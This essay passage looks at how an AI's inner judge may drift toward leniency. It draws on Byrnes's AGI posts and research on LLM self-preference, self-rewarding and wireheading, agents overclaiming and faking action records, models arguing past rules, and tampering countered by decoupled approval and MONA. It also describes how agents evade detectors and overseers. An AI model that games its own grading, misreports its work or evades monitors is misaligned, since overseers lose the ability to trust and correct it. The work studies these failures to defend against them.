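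Critics answer that this only moves the problem. An agent that wants its customer to be well supplied must still decide which plans will achieve that, and it can be wrong, perhaps because it wants to be. Its designers may also have given it a slightly different value from the one they intended, so we should compare the danger of a fooled judge with the danger of a wrong value before preferring either approach. Another reply is that a thoughtful agent would try not to exploit errors in its own grader. Turner's defenders say it would try to avoid this only if it cared about something besides the grade.

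How strongly Turner's objection applies to Byrnes's proposal therefore depends on what the reward trains the agent to want. If the agent comes to value honesty, and imagined approval only helped it learn to do so, the objection is much weaker. If it comes to value the imagined approval itself, the objection applies in full. Byrnes thinks humans have both motives, but nobody knows what their relative strength would be in a brain-like AGI.

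### Can a mind edit itself?

A reader of Byrnes's posts suggested that the human inner judge is hard to cheat because people can't edit their own minds. This is partly true. Kunda argued that people need reasons they can believe, and they may not find any in the facts.

But people do change the judge indirectly. The interns in Bonn gave less weight to awkward evidence after spending twenty minutes on a speech, and some people remembered giving more money than they had given minutes earlier. Byrnes concedes that some people alter an imagined judge openly, by writing themselves into stories in which their favourite cartoon character compliments them. He thinks this is very uncommon, and these writers presumably know that they made up the compliment. Still, only the person imagining a character controls what it thinks. Someone who pictures his hero as a little more understanding each year is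 doing the same thing less obviously.

A machine may lack even the limits that people have. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run any code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An AGI that could read and rewrite its own program might make its inner judge lenient in one step, without having to find a believable excuse.

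Such an agent would need a motive to reshape its judge. Byrnes expects an agent with ordinary goals to guard them. An agent that wants to cure cancer, for example, would refuse an edit that made it indifferent, because it wants to keep that goal until it finds the cure. But he thinks the desire for approval gives people little of this resistance to change. Someone whose friends and heroes admire people who grow and change their minds will want to be like that too. Most of us welcome growth and object to brainwashing, and we use our present values to tell them apart.

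Having the present judge score each change doesn't prevent gradual drift. Suppose on Monday the judge approves a small change in himself because it looks like growth, and on Tuesday the changed judge approves another. Each change passes the test, but the Monday judge might have been horrified by the judge of a year later. An agent that could make each edit in a second could make a year's worth within minutes. It would be safer if its judge considered where the whole series of changes was leading before he approved the first one.

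### Would a foresighted agent notice?

Byrnes has worried about this kind of slide, and he presents the arguments as a debate between an imagined pessimist and optimist. The pessimist describes an AGI that wants everyone to be blissful and also wants to follow society's norms. It wouldn't force bliss on anyone, but it might gradually and unintentionally shift the norms in that direction, until people accepted something they would once have rejected. The optimist replies that an agent proud of its good character would notice that its behaviour was shifting other people's judgment, and would disapprove. The pessimist says that human culture has drifted a long way with hardly anybody thinking ahead. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single powerful AGI could plan.

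Byrnes concludes that the slide is a real danger in practice, though he no longer thinks it unavoidable in principle. The optimist is right that foresight can help. Suppose the hay agent foresees, before its first late delivery, that after 100 more deliveries it will be more than five days late and think nothing of it. Its present judge, who allows no lateness, would be appalled, and the agent would have a strong reason to deliver on time.

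But to predict this drift, the agent has to know that it oversteps by half a day each time, and it tells its judge that it is on time. If it believes its own account, it will predict no drift. If it partly believes it, and thinks it oversteps by a twentieth of a day, it will expect the standard to move by half a day over 100 deliveries, which may not seem worth worrying about. An agent that predicts everything else very well can still misjudge this, because its forecast uses the same flattering account that causes the drift.

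The agent would also struggle to notice the change by looking back. If it recorded only whether each load was on time, its records show 100 punctual deliveries. If it recorded the dates, it can see that the last load was over five days late, but its current judge thinks that is fine. It would see a problem only if it wanted to judge the deliveries by its original standard and did so. Some people do this when they find an old diary and are ashamed of how they have changed, while others smile at how strict they used to be.

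The optimist's agent must also care enough about the drift to give something up to prevent it. Byrnes's pessimist doubts that a concern about the distant future would outweigh what the agent wants now, and the optimist admits he can't guarantee that it would. He thinks there should be some strength of feeling for other people's happiness that influences the agent without overwhelming its other motives, but Byrnes doesn't know how to find it.

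### When disapproval does not register

Foresight and pride can correct the agent only if it feels disapproval. Byrnes lists five ways that someone's disapproval can fail to hurt a person. The person may not be paying attention to the other's reaction, or may be paying attention in a way that doesn't set off the usual response to another human being. He may see the other as an enemy, or as too unimportant to matter. Or he may wrongly think that the other is pleased. Byrnes adds that people have a motive to bring these situations about, because disapproval is unpleasant. Someone whose friends dislike his hobby stops mentioning it to them, and he may eventually drop them for new friends who find it interesting.

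The horse seller could use any of these. He can avoid the buyer's street or treat the complaint as routine business. He can decide that the buyer is a cheat who tried to force down his price, or a person of no importance. He can also mistake the buyer's stiff politeness for goodwill. None of this changes his idea of right conduct, but each removes a chance for a real person to correct it. The drift model counted such chances as complaints, so a man who arranges never to feel a complaint reduces their number to nearly zero.

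Power makes the avoidance easier. Byrnes thinks powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers partly because they enjoy approval as much as anybody and can choose their company. The people around them also become more flattering, since everyone especially wants the approval of important people. He considers himself frank, but says he has felt an unusually strong urge to please famous people he admires right away. A very capable AGI might have the same effect on the people who were supposed to tell it when it was wrong.

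Designers could block some of these routes. Byrnes suggests that they might build an AGI that never treats anyone as an enemy. Making sure that it sees people as important is harder. One of his readers pointed out that people can see that birds have preferences and still don't care whether a bird approves of their lunch, and asked whether an AGI would regard people in the same way. Byrnes answered that the programmers would have settings to adjust, but that nobody could discuss them properly without a much more detailed plan. The horse seller who never thinks about the buyer gets the same relief as one who despises him, and this route may be the hardest to block, because an agent that thinks for itself has to choose what to think about.

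A reader of *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* worried more generally that if imagined approval diverges from what is actually good, "there is no feedback loop to correct it". Someone who wants to be warm can discover that his thermometer is broken because he still feels cold. But a man who wants his hero's approval feels just as proud if he imagines his hero wrongly as he would if he imagined him correctly.

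The comment is strictly true of a judge who has lost all contact with real people, such as a cartoon character or somebody long dead. Most people's inner judges have some contact. The horse seller will meet the buyer again, or hear what the farrier says about him. In Byrnes's account, too, imagined approval gets its force from real approval, so an agent's inner judge might fade or change if the agent stopped meeting people. His pessimist says that people do start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One ruler is weak evidence, especially as Lee did not have absolute power.

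The independence that makes the inner judge valuable also makes him hard to correct. Byrnes believes that some people will stand by their idea of themselves even when they are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it. Smith would have admired this in Jean Calas, who was innocent. But a fanatic can be equally steady, and neither man can tell from how firmly his inner judge supports him whether he is the innocent man or the fanatic.

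Other agents may not provide the missing correction either. Another reader of the same post asked what would happen if many copies of one AI came to want their own group's approval instead of human approval, and the group's values then drifted. Each copy would have many real spectators who reacted to it honestly, but if they all gave the same flattering account of their late deliveries, none of them would complain. Smith found the same thing in factions, whose members constantly correct one another on everything except what they have all agreed to excuse.

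## Do language models go easy on themselves as judges?

Like the agent Byrnes imagines, a language model can act as its own judge. Developers often have a model do a task and then instruct it to grade the result, because models write far more than people can check. The developers may use the grades to pick the best answer or to train the model further. Researchers can compare these grades with those given by human readers, other models or an automatic test.

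These comparisons can show whether the judge's verdict is too lenient, and sometimes whether the leniency comes from its standard, its account of the work, or only the mark it reports. But they can't establish self-deceit in Smith's sense, because nobody knows whether a low mark hurts a model.

### Preferring its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave pairs of summaries of the same news article to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The judging model had written one summary and a person or another model had written the other, but the researchers did not say which was which. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. They could also recognise them to some extent, and GPT-4 did so 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries,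 the preference rose and fell with recognition.

This doesn't prove that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. To test this more directly, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or to Llama 2.

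The preference has persisted in later models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and even models whose answers were among the worst did this. Neither the quality of the answers nor the order in which the judge saw them explained the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same preference in every model it tested that handles both images and text, though GPT-4o showed relatively little of it. Judges also tended to favour models from the same family. In nine of the 12 pairings between different models built on Alibaba's Qwen, the judge was biased in favour of the other model.

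Shared taste could explain much of this, as it could when believers expected God to agree with them. A model writes the kind of answer it rates highly, so we should expect it to rate its own answers highly. Taste should matter less when a judge has an exact checklist, but *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of claims about self-improving AI systems, cites evidence that the preference persists even then. Either way, the judge's standard hasn't changed. It suited the author from the start because the judge and the author are the same model.

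### Judging what it has just done

A model may also go easy on its own work because it judges the work while still producing it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 improve 23 college application essays over five rounds. One copy of the model marked each draft and gave advice, and another rewrote it, with no retraining of either copy. The judge's marks rose and stayed high, while human graders using the same marking guide saw little lasting improvement and marked the last drafts down. The human marks kept rising along with the model's only on grammar and punctuation.

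Pan and colleagues also showed the drafts, one at a time, to a copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the conversation, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The model's standard for a good essay had therefore not changed, and the gap between the judge and the human graders came from the history the judge shared with the author. When the two had seen different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the same effect.

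In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the same work in different situations. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch, a small change to a program meant to fix a fault, and the program's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The model then rated how likely the patch was to be correct, either in the same reply or in its next one, with the patch in the conversation as its own earlier message. For comparison, the model also rated the same patch when a user presented it in a new conversation without naming its author.

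When the model rated patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was the model's own earlier message, and to 89% when the model rated it in the same reply. The ratings of working patches rose only a little, while those of broken patches, where a strict judge is most useful, rose more.

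Some of the changes were much larger. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Changes toward harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

Telling the judge in a new conversation that it had written the patch changed the average rating by no more than about half a point out of 10. In the patch experiments, the bias mostly disappeared when a different model had written the patch, even if the researchers had placed it among the judge's own messages. The bias was also weaker in simpler tests. When ten models rated the harm in essays they had not written, presenting the essays as their own made seven of them harsher on average.

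The patch and the question were the same in each condition, but the model's estimate of whether the patch would work changed, so the fault was in the account rather than the standard. The interns in Bonn similarly went on misjudging the theft case after they had finished their speeches. With a model, though, a developer decides when to ask. Khullar and colleagues point out that asking in the same conversation is simpler and can be cheaper, so a developer may choose the more lenient judge just to save money.

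Newer models also overrate their own work on long tasks. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on large programming tasks with hidden tests by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave some of its runs marks in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50. On one task, two models judged that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70 per cent, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77 per cent of the time but achieved it 22 per cent of the time.

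This is weaker evidence of partiality than the experiment with patches, because a programmer who has missed a mistake can't mark himself down for it. But he can allow for mistakes he has probably missed, and these agents did not allow for nearly enough. Kaddour and colleagues found that the agents tended to distinguish successes from failures better before starting a task than when reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Smith thought that people are the worst judges of themselves before they act, when they are gripped by a passion. An agent that hasn't begun has no such passion, and no work of its own to defend. The agents' estimates were most accurate when the researchers told them to look for bugs, which is roughly Butler's advice to imagine an enemy.

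A model that gives a flattering report of its own work may be trying to mislead others rather than deceiving itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left work unfinished and gave misleading reports about it. One explanation is that their training rewarded them for appearing to finish work, since claiming to have done a tedious job takes little effort however hard the job becomes. The paper also mentions an incident in which agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that expected an outside scorer to read the records of their actions tried out ways of tampering with those records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked actions.

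### When the mark becomes the reward

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on its own verdicts, which the experiments with essays and patches did not do. The model wrote four answers to each question and marked each out of five, and the researchers trained it to prefer its best-marked answer to its worst. The newly trained model then did the marking in the next round. On answers that people had also ranked, its agreement with them rose from 78.7 per cent of pairs before this training to 80.4 per cent after one round and 81.7 per cent after two, although nobody had given it more examples of judging.

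Marking every answer more generously would have made no difference in this set-up, because the training used only the order of the marks. Training could still reinforce the judge's preference for certain kinds of answers. The answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to have higher estimated quality. They left open whether a model trained this way could learn to exploit its own marking.

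Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave their models a stronger incentive to go easy on themselves. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit sums and summarise news stories in a sentence. After each answer the model graded itself from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, so a model whose answer deserved 0.2 could still earn 1 by grading it 1. In another condition the model still graded itself, but an outside measure set the reward.

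When a model's own grade was its reward, the reward on summaries climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Models rewarded by the outside measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20. On summaries, the self-given grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they were used as the reward and by 0.55 when they weren't. Comparing these two gaps is more informative than looking at either alone, because the researchers measured accuracy by overlap with a reference text, and a good summary can score low on that. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on the arithmetic problems but still inflated its grades.

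The experiment shows a change only in the reported mark. A model can learn to write 1 after every answer without internally rating bad summaries any higher. It might still choose correctly if asked which of two summaries was better.

A model can also learn from its own judgment without writing out a verdict. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a common reward, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The first earns -0.51 and the second -0.92, so training makes the first more likely, which raises its reward again. The model ends up certain of the answer it favored at the start, which helps only if such answers are usually right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards based on a model's own certainty or majority vote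 eventually fail, whatever the training settings. Some models learned to give very brief answers, because a short answer has a higher total probability than a long one, and others repeated themselves.

The experiment in *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a judge that reshapes itself. A model decided whether an answer met each of several criteria and gave its reasons. A copy of the model then checked the judging, and the copy's score was the judge's reward. The researchers updated the copy to match the judge after every training step.

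At first the judge and the checker both answered YES or NO. Because they were the same model, training that made the judge more likely to write YES did the same to the checker, so the reward rose while accuracy stalled. Liu and colleagues then had the checker give a single score from 0 to 4 instead. This made a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters 12.9 points more accurate on human-verified examples. The model also did better than a version whose checker stayed fixed, so training the checker helped.

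Late in training, the judge kept gaining accuracy on the validation examples, but its checker's marks drifted away from the human-verified ones. Unlike in the YES and NO version, where the model had only become more likely to write one word, the checker was now applying its standard less well than before. The researchers could tell only because they had kept a set of human-marked examples.

Marks can rise even when the judge does not change. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a model whose pass rate with its judge rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of its answers that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, which suggests that the answers had become more convincing. In *MetaRubric* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained on marks that a separate model gave its medical answers. The marks rose while a panel of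 three stronger judges scored the answers lower, because the training judge had been giving credit for information that the answers did not contain. An agent can thus find the weaknesses of an outside judge too, as Turner's argument about grader optimisation would lead us to expect.

Researchers have discussed drifting standards more than they have measured them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that graders can become more permissive while the systems they grade get no better. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for a change in what a written criterion means in practice while its wording stays the same. It proposes measuring this drift as one minus the correlation between a judge's present marks and its original ones, but nobody has yet validated this measure empirically.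 It would also miss leniency that raises every mark equally. Suppose a judge gives five answers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and later raises each mark by one. The correlation is perfect, so the measured drift is zero, although three answers now reach a pass mark of 6 and only two did before.

### Arguing past a rule

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can see what happens when a rule conflicts with what training has rewarded. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded Llama 3 8B for behaviour such as complying with harmful requests or recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave it principles that required the opposite and told it to reason through them. The longer the training went on, the less the model followed the principles and the more its reasoning consisted of excuses. In one case the principles favoured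 long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, arguing that the later one might not be needed in a year. In another, it justified a racist essay by saying that the essay would make people angry and so lead to social change.

The excuses also appeared when the training had rewarded nothing harmful. A model trained to prefer safe bets produced arguments for caution when its principles called for risk, and a model trained to prefer risky bets did the reverse.

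To measure the excuses, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score how genuine the reasoning was from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples and was within a point of Gemini on 46. They ran each experiment only once, with fewer than 240 training examples. In the main version, they asked the model for the correct answer before it considered the principles, which encouraged it to justify a choice it had already made. Without that question, the model obeyed the principles more often, but in most settings it still obeyed them less as training went on. Such reasoning can also mislead a smaller model that monitors it.

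The model saw the same principles throughout, and only its reading of them changed. Smith's quibbler also keeps his principle but reinterprets it when he asks whether a theft would really do any harm. But the model's reward came from outside and depended on its final choice, so the model was not seeking the approval of a judge that it then corrupted. Training had settled what the model would do, and its reasoning had to fit that choice.

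*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) extends the result to models whose rules came from earlier training. When further training taught these models to answer harmful requests, their reasoning narrowed the rules until the requests fell outside them. A person does the same when they decide that "Tuesday, if I can" was never a promise. The model gpt-oss-20b, which had no such character training, often gave no justification for its answers and began to lie more on a test of honesty. The models with trained rules lied only slightly more, having explained away one rule and kept most of the others.

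These excuses are probably not just imitations of human writing. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with language models that had not been assigned a personality, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. Political opinions differ from broken rules, but the comparison suggests that conflicting rewards produced the excuses.

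### What carries over to an inner judge

An agent like Alex would consult a learned picture of another person, but the judge in these experiments usually applied a marking guide or its own taste. Another person's taste might be a better check. The Christians in the survey, for example, admitted that Jesus would disagree with them about some things. None of the experiments asked a model to judge its work as a particular person whose reactions it had learned to predict, so we can't tell from them how lenient such a judge would be.

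It also matters whether reward can train the judge. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model wrote the grade, and training strengthened whichever grades had received high reward. Suppose instead that an agent learned its picture of Hugh only by predicting how the real Hugh reacts. A flattering prediction would give it pleasure, but that pleasure wouldn't make its later predictions more flattering, and Hugh's next real reaction would be evidence against the flattery. Designers would have to keep learning from reward separate from learning to predict. The first version of the judge that Liu and colleagues built shows how easily the two can mix when they share one set of parameters.

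Keeping them apart would not remove the leniency that Pan and colleagues and Khullar and colleagues found, which came from models judging work in the same context in which they had done it, not from training on verdicts. A developer can avoid most of that leniency by having the model judge the work in a new conversation. An inner judge can't do the same, because it learns of each plan from the mind that thought of it.

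Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model made its judge lenient because it predicted that leniency would raise its reward. Africa and Ting's models learned over 500 rounds that high grades earned more reward, which is closer to the hay agent's unplanned drift than to its scheme for voiding a promise. They were also small models with no other way to cheat. The two researchers warn that larger ones might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. A model that understood its situation might even inflate grades that did not affect its reward, if it expected people to use them in deciding whether to deploy it.

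## What could keep an inner judge honest while it still learns?

An inner judge can correct the mistakes it started with only if it keeps learning, but it may then learn to excuse the person it judges. Liu and colleagues found that their model did better with a checker that learned than with a fixed one, but the learning checker eventually drifted. A good safeguard would allow useful changes and block harmful ones, even in a mind that may prefer the harmful ones.

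### Two dilemmas

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes points out that a brain-like AGI would change its beliefs and its desires by separate processes. A person can learn that the capital of Uganda is Kampala without changing what they want, whereas trying a new hobby and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. An AGI that stopped learning about the world would be nearly useless, but its designers could stop reward from changing what it wants, or allow this only in certain situations.

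Byrnes describes a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Suppose an AGI is given labels for honest and dishonest acts, and these labels shape its immediate feelings about such acts. If it keeps learning from the labels, new technology will sooner or later create situations in which they no longer match what the designers meant. The AGI may also create such situations itself, for example by forcing people to praise it. If it stops learning from the labels, its understanding of the world will still change, until its old feelings no longer mean what they used to.

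A boy who learns honesty from his father's frowns faces the same choice. If he keeps learning from them all his life, he may discover that his father frowns only at the wrongs he finds out about, and come to feel that hiding things from him is fine. If he stops learning at fifteen, he will feel strongly that it is wrong to hide a horse's lame leg from a buyer, but he may feel nothing when he sells a car without mentioning its cracked engine.

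Byrnes thinks people underestimate how badly a frozen judge would cope with new cases. Suppose an AGI wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking him out of his faith would be helpful in some senses but not in others. A person would consider the case from several angles, notice how each one felt, and reach a view. An AGI without human-like moral feelings would have no such feelings to consult, so it might decide almost at random. Words such as "flourishing" make this problem easy to miss because they partly just mean "good". When we ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, we use all our moral judgment without noticing.

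A judge that stops learning can also stay too severe. Byrnes compares this to a spider phobia. The thought of a spider sets off the fear, and the brain then gets no signal that the spider was harmless, so seeing thousands of harmless spiders may not cure the phobia. Someone who learned as a child to be ashamed of asking for money might similarly feel ashamed whenever he charged a fair price.

Byrnes's other dilemma is whether designers should lock in some of an AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they don't, they can't predict what it will want after great changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral progress and build something that may break when the world changes.

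Byrnes says he used to keep rejecting one plan because it let the AGI's values drift and the next because it froze them. He now accepts both dilemmas as facts of life, since humans would face them even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he would mostly let the AGI keep learning, as people do, and trust it to use foresight to protect the values it cares about. He would also postpone some of the problem by asking it to think about dangerous technologies before anyone builds them, although he admits that philosophy alone can overturn a mind's ideas.

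People sometimes protect their values by foresight. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them, and a horse dealer could stay away from the other dealers at the fair for the same reason. But this protects bad values as well as good ones, since a dishonest dealer can avoid the customers who might make him ashamed. Foresight also doesn't help an agent that believes its own flattering account, as the hay agent does.

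### Telling learning from corruption

If a judge is going to change, somebody has to be able to tell improvement from corruption. When the man who sold the lame horse decided that every dealer hides something, he failed in several ways, and each failure suggests a test.

We can ask whether the changes in a person's judgment keep favouring him. Suppose a horse dealer changes his mind about ten questions of fair dealing, and nine of the changes leave him with fewer duties. If changes were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favour him only about one time in a hundred. But a judge that started out too severe ought to become more lenient, so this pattern doesn't prove corruption. We can also ask whether the dealer's learning was riggable, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. For example, when he spends an evening with friends who all hide lameness in their horses, he knows beforehand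 that he will come home thinking better of himself.

We can also ask whether he would accept his new view if he were in the other person's place. This test catches most excuses, but it misses faults that a whole trade shares. If every hay merchant delivers late, each may honestly accept lateness from the others when he buys hay, even though the horses go hungry.

Finally, we can ask whether his earlier judge would accept the new view after hearing the same facts. If the hay agent learns that a customer is away until Tuesday, its original judge would allow a Tuesday delivery. But it is hard to decide what counts as a fact. If the earlier judge hears only about dates and horses, he will reject some real moral progress, because people often improve through experiences and arguments. But if he also goes through everything that changed the later judge's mind, including a year in bad company, he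 will probably accept the corruption too. This is a smaller version of Byrnes's dilemma about values.

The table applies the tests to four changes in a dealer's judgment.

| Change | Does it favour him? | Would he accept it as the buyer? | Would his earlier judge accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a sale, he decides that every dealer hides something | Yes | No | No |
| A farrier shows him that a horse's stiffness is harmless, and he stops mentioning it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
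| He comes to think that silence about a lame leg is fraud | No | Yes | No |
| He joins a sect and comes to think that all profit is theft | No | Yes | No |

The tests separate the excuse from the farrier's lesson, although both favour the dealer. But they give the same results for his new honesty and his new sect, which most people would judge very differently. So the tests can help us detect self-deceit, which serves the self-deceiver, but we can't use them to determine which unselfish changes are improvements.

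A dealer who applies the tests to himself can cheat on them, for example by imagining himself as a buyer who rides gently. He does better if he expects someone else to question him. In the experiments by Tetlock that Kunda described, having to justify an opinion helped only people who were told about this before they saw the evidence. The dealer should therefore arrange to be questioned before he shows the horse, and by someone whose opinion he can't predict, since otherwise he can prepare what that person wants to hear. He could also write down beforehand what a buyer might complain about, so that he still has the list if he later explains away the three lame days. Butler's imagined enemy would ask for such a list, and software agents judged their own work more accurately when researchers told them to look for bugs.

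### Keeping a copy of the old judge

A developer can store a copy of a machine's inner judge and consult it years later, which no person can do with his own. If the copy gave all the rewards, the agent would gain nothing by changing its current judge, but it could still search for the copy's mistakes, as Turner warned.

The copy is more useful as an alarm. Suppose the hay agent's developers store its judge before the first delivery and use the copy to evaluate the hundredth. If the agent reports a late load as on time, the copy will approve it, because it applies its strict standard to a false account. So the developers need to get the dates from somebody else, such as the customer who signed for the hay. The copy will then flag the delay, and a person can check whether the agent has been making excuses or the customer asked for later deliveries.

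As the copy ages, more of its objections will come from ignorance, and checking them takes time. The developers could replace it each year after reviewing what had changed. But a reviewer might approve many small changes that add up to a large one, so they would do better to keep the first copy too and compare every new judge with it.

### Asking about what the agent did not do

In ordinary training, an agent acts and then learns from a rating of that action. If the action also influenced the person giving the rating, the agent learns from a corrupted rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that at each step the agent should pick two actions independently from its current policy, carry out one, and learn from a rating of the other.

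To see why this works, suppose an agent can either do its owner's accounts or bring him brandy. When sober, the owner rates the accounts 6 out of 10 and the brandy 3, but brandy makes him add 4 to any rating he gives that evening. The agent does each task half the time.

| What it asks about | Rating after it did the accounts | Rating after it brought brandy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts | 6 | 10 | 8 |
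| The brandy | 3 | 7 | 5 |

An agent that always asks about what it has just done hears 6 for the accounts and 7 for the brandy, so it learns to bring brandy. An agent that chooses its question independently of what it has done hears an average of 8 for the accounts and 5 for the brandy. The brandy has raised both averages by 2, so the accounts are still 3 points ahead, as they are when the owner is sober. Uesato and colleagues proved more generally that if tampering raises every rating equally, an agent of the second kind learns on average as it would from honest ratings.

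They admit that this condition is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. If brandy made the owner add 7 to his rating of brandy and nothing to his rating of the accounts, the agent would hear 6 for the accounts and an average of 6.5 for the brandy. Excuses work the same way. A seller who persuades himself that the horse was only stiff rates his silence more highly, but his rating of telling the buyer doesn't rise.

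The result then depends on the agent's early habits. If it brings brandy a fraction p of the time, the average rating for brandy is 3 + 7p, which exceeds 6 only when p is above about 43 per cent. An agent that seldom brought brandy at first would learn to bring it even less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method may still work when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to others.

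They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An agent that learned from ordinary rewards tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes and collected almost no apples. Agents that learned from ratings of their own actions tampered in 18 or 26 per cent of episodes, depending on the learning method. When the ratings were of independently chosen actions, those rates fell to 6 and 12 per cent. An agent whose rewards did not depend on the blocks also disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, so some of the remaining disturbances were probably accidental.

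Uesato and colleagues also tried punishing the ordinary agent whenever a detector caught it tampering. The detector worked well on agents that had not trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes. In the same way, a judge who objects only to large lapses could teach an agent to commit small ones.

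Only modest evidence supports the method. The ratings came from a program that had already learned the task from true rewards, and each result is an average of two training runs. Human ratings would cost much more, since the agents took roughly 100 million steps. People would also have to rate actions the agent never took, without seeing what would have happened. An inner judge has a further difficulty, because it shares a mind with the agent and may know what the agent just did when it considers the other action.

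### Approval before the outcome

Even the agents that asked about their own actions rarely went out of their way to tamper. They tampered when they came across the blocks, but their training gave them no credit for creating opportunities to do so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made this the basis of a training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In ordinary training, a step earns credit for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, it earns only its own immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

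This removes the hay agent's reward for talking itself out of its promise on Thursday so that it can sell the hay elsewhere on Friday. Ordinary training would reward Thursday's self-persuasion for Friday's profit and approval. Under MONA, Thursday's step would earn only the rating an overseer gave it that day, and he would have no reason to rate it highly.

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to lower the standard by which it would be judged, by writing tests that were correct but very easy. Its programs scored well on those tests and badly on separate tests that the researchers had kept back. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests and higher on the separate ones.

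In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. This time, models in ordinary training distorted the account. They avoided mentioning nationality but described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based their decisions on the tone. The MONA models did about as well as was possible without using nationality.

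The last setting was a toy world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could score with both, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast and began to test approval that a program learns to give, which would matter for an inner judge.

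The protection depends on the overseer rating how good a step seems, without waiting to see how it turns out. In one variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each case and used its score as the rating. The model in training soon learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating came back. They expect a range of intermediate cases. For example, an overseer could ask a betting market how well each step would turn out, but traders who spotted the hidden nationality might bet on success without mentioning why.

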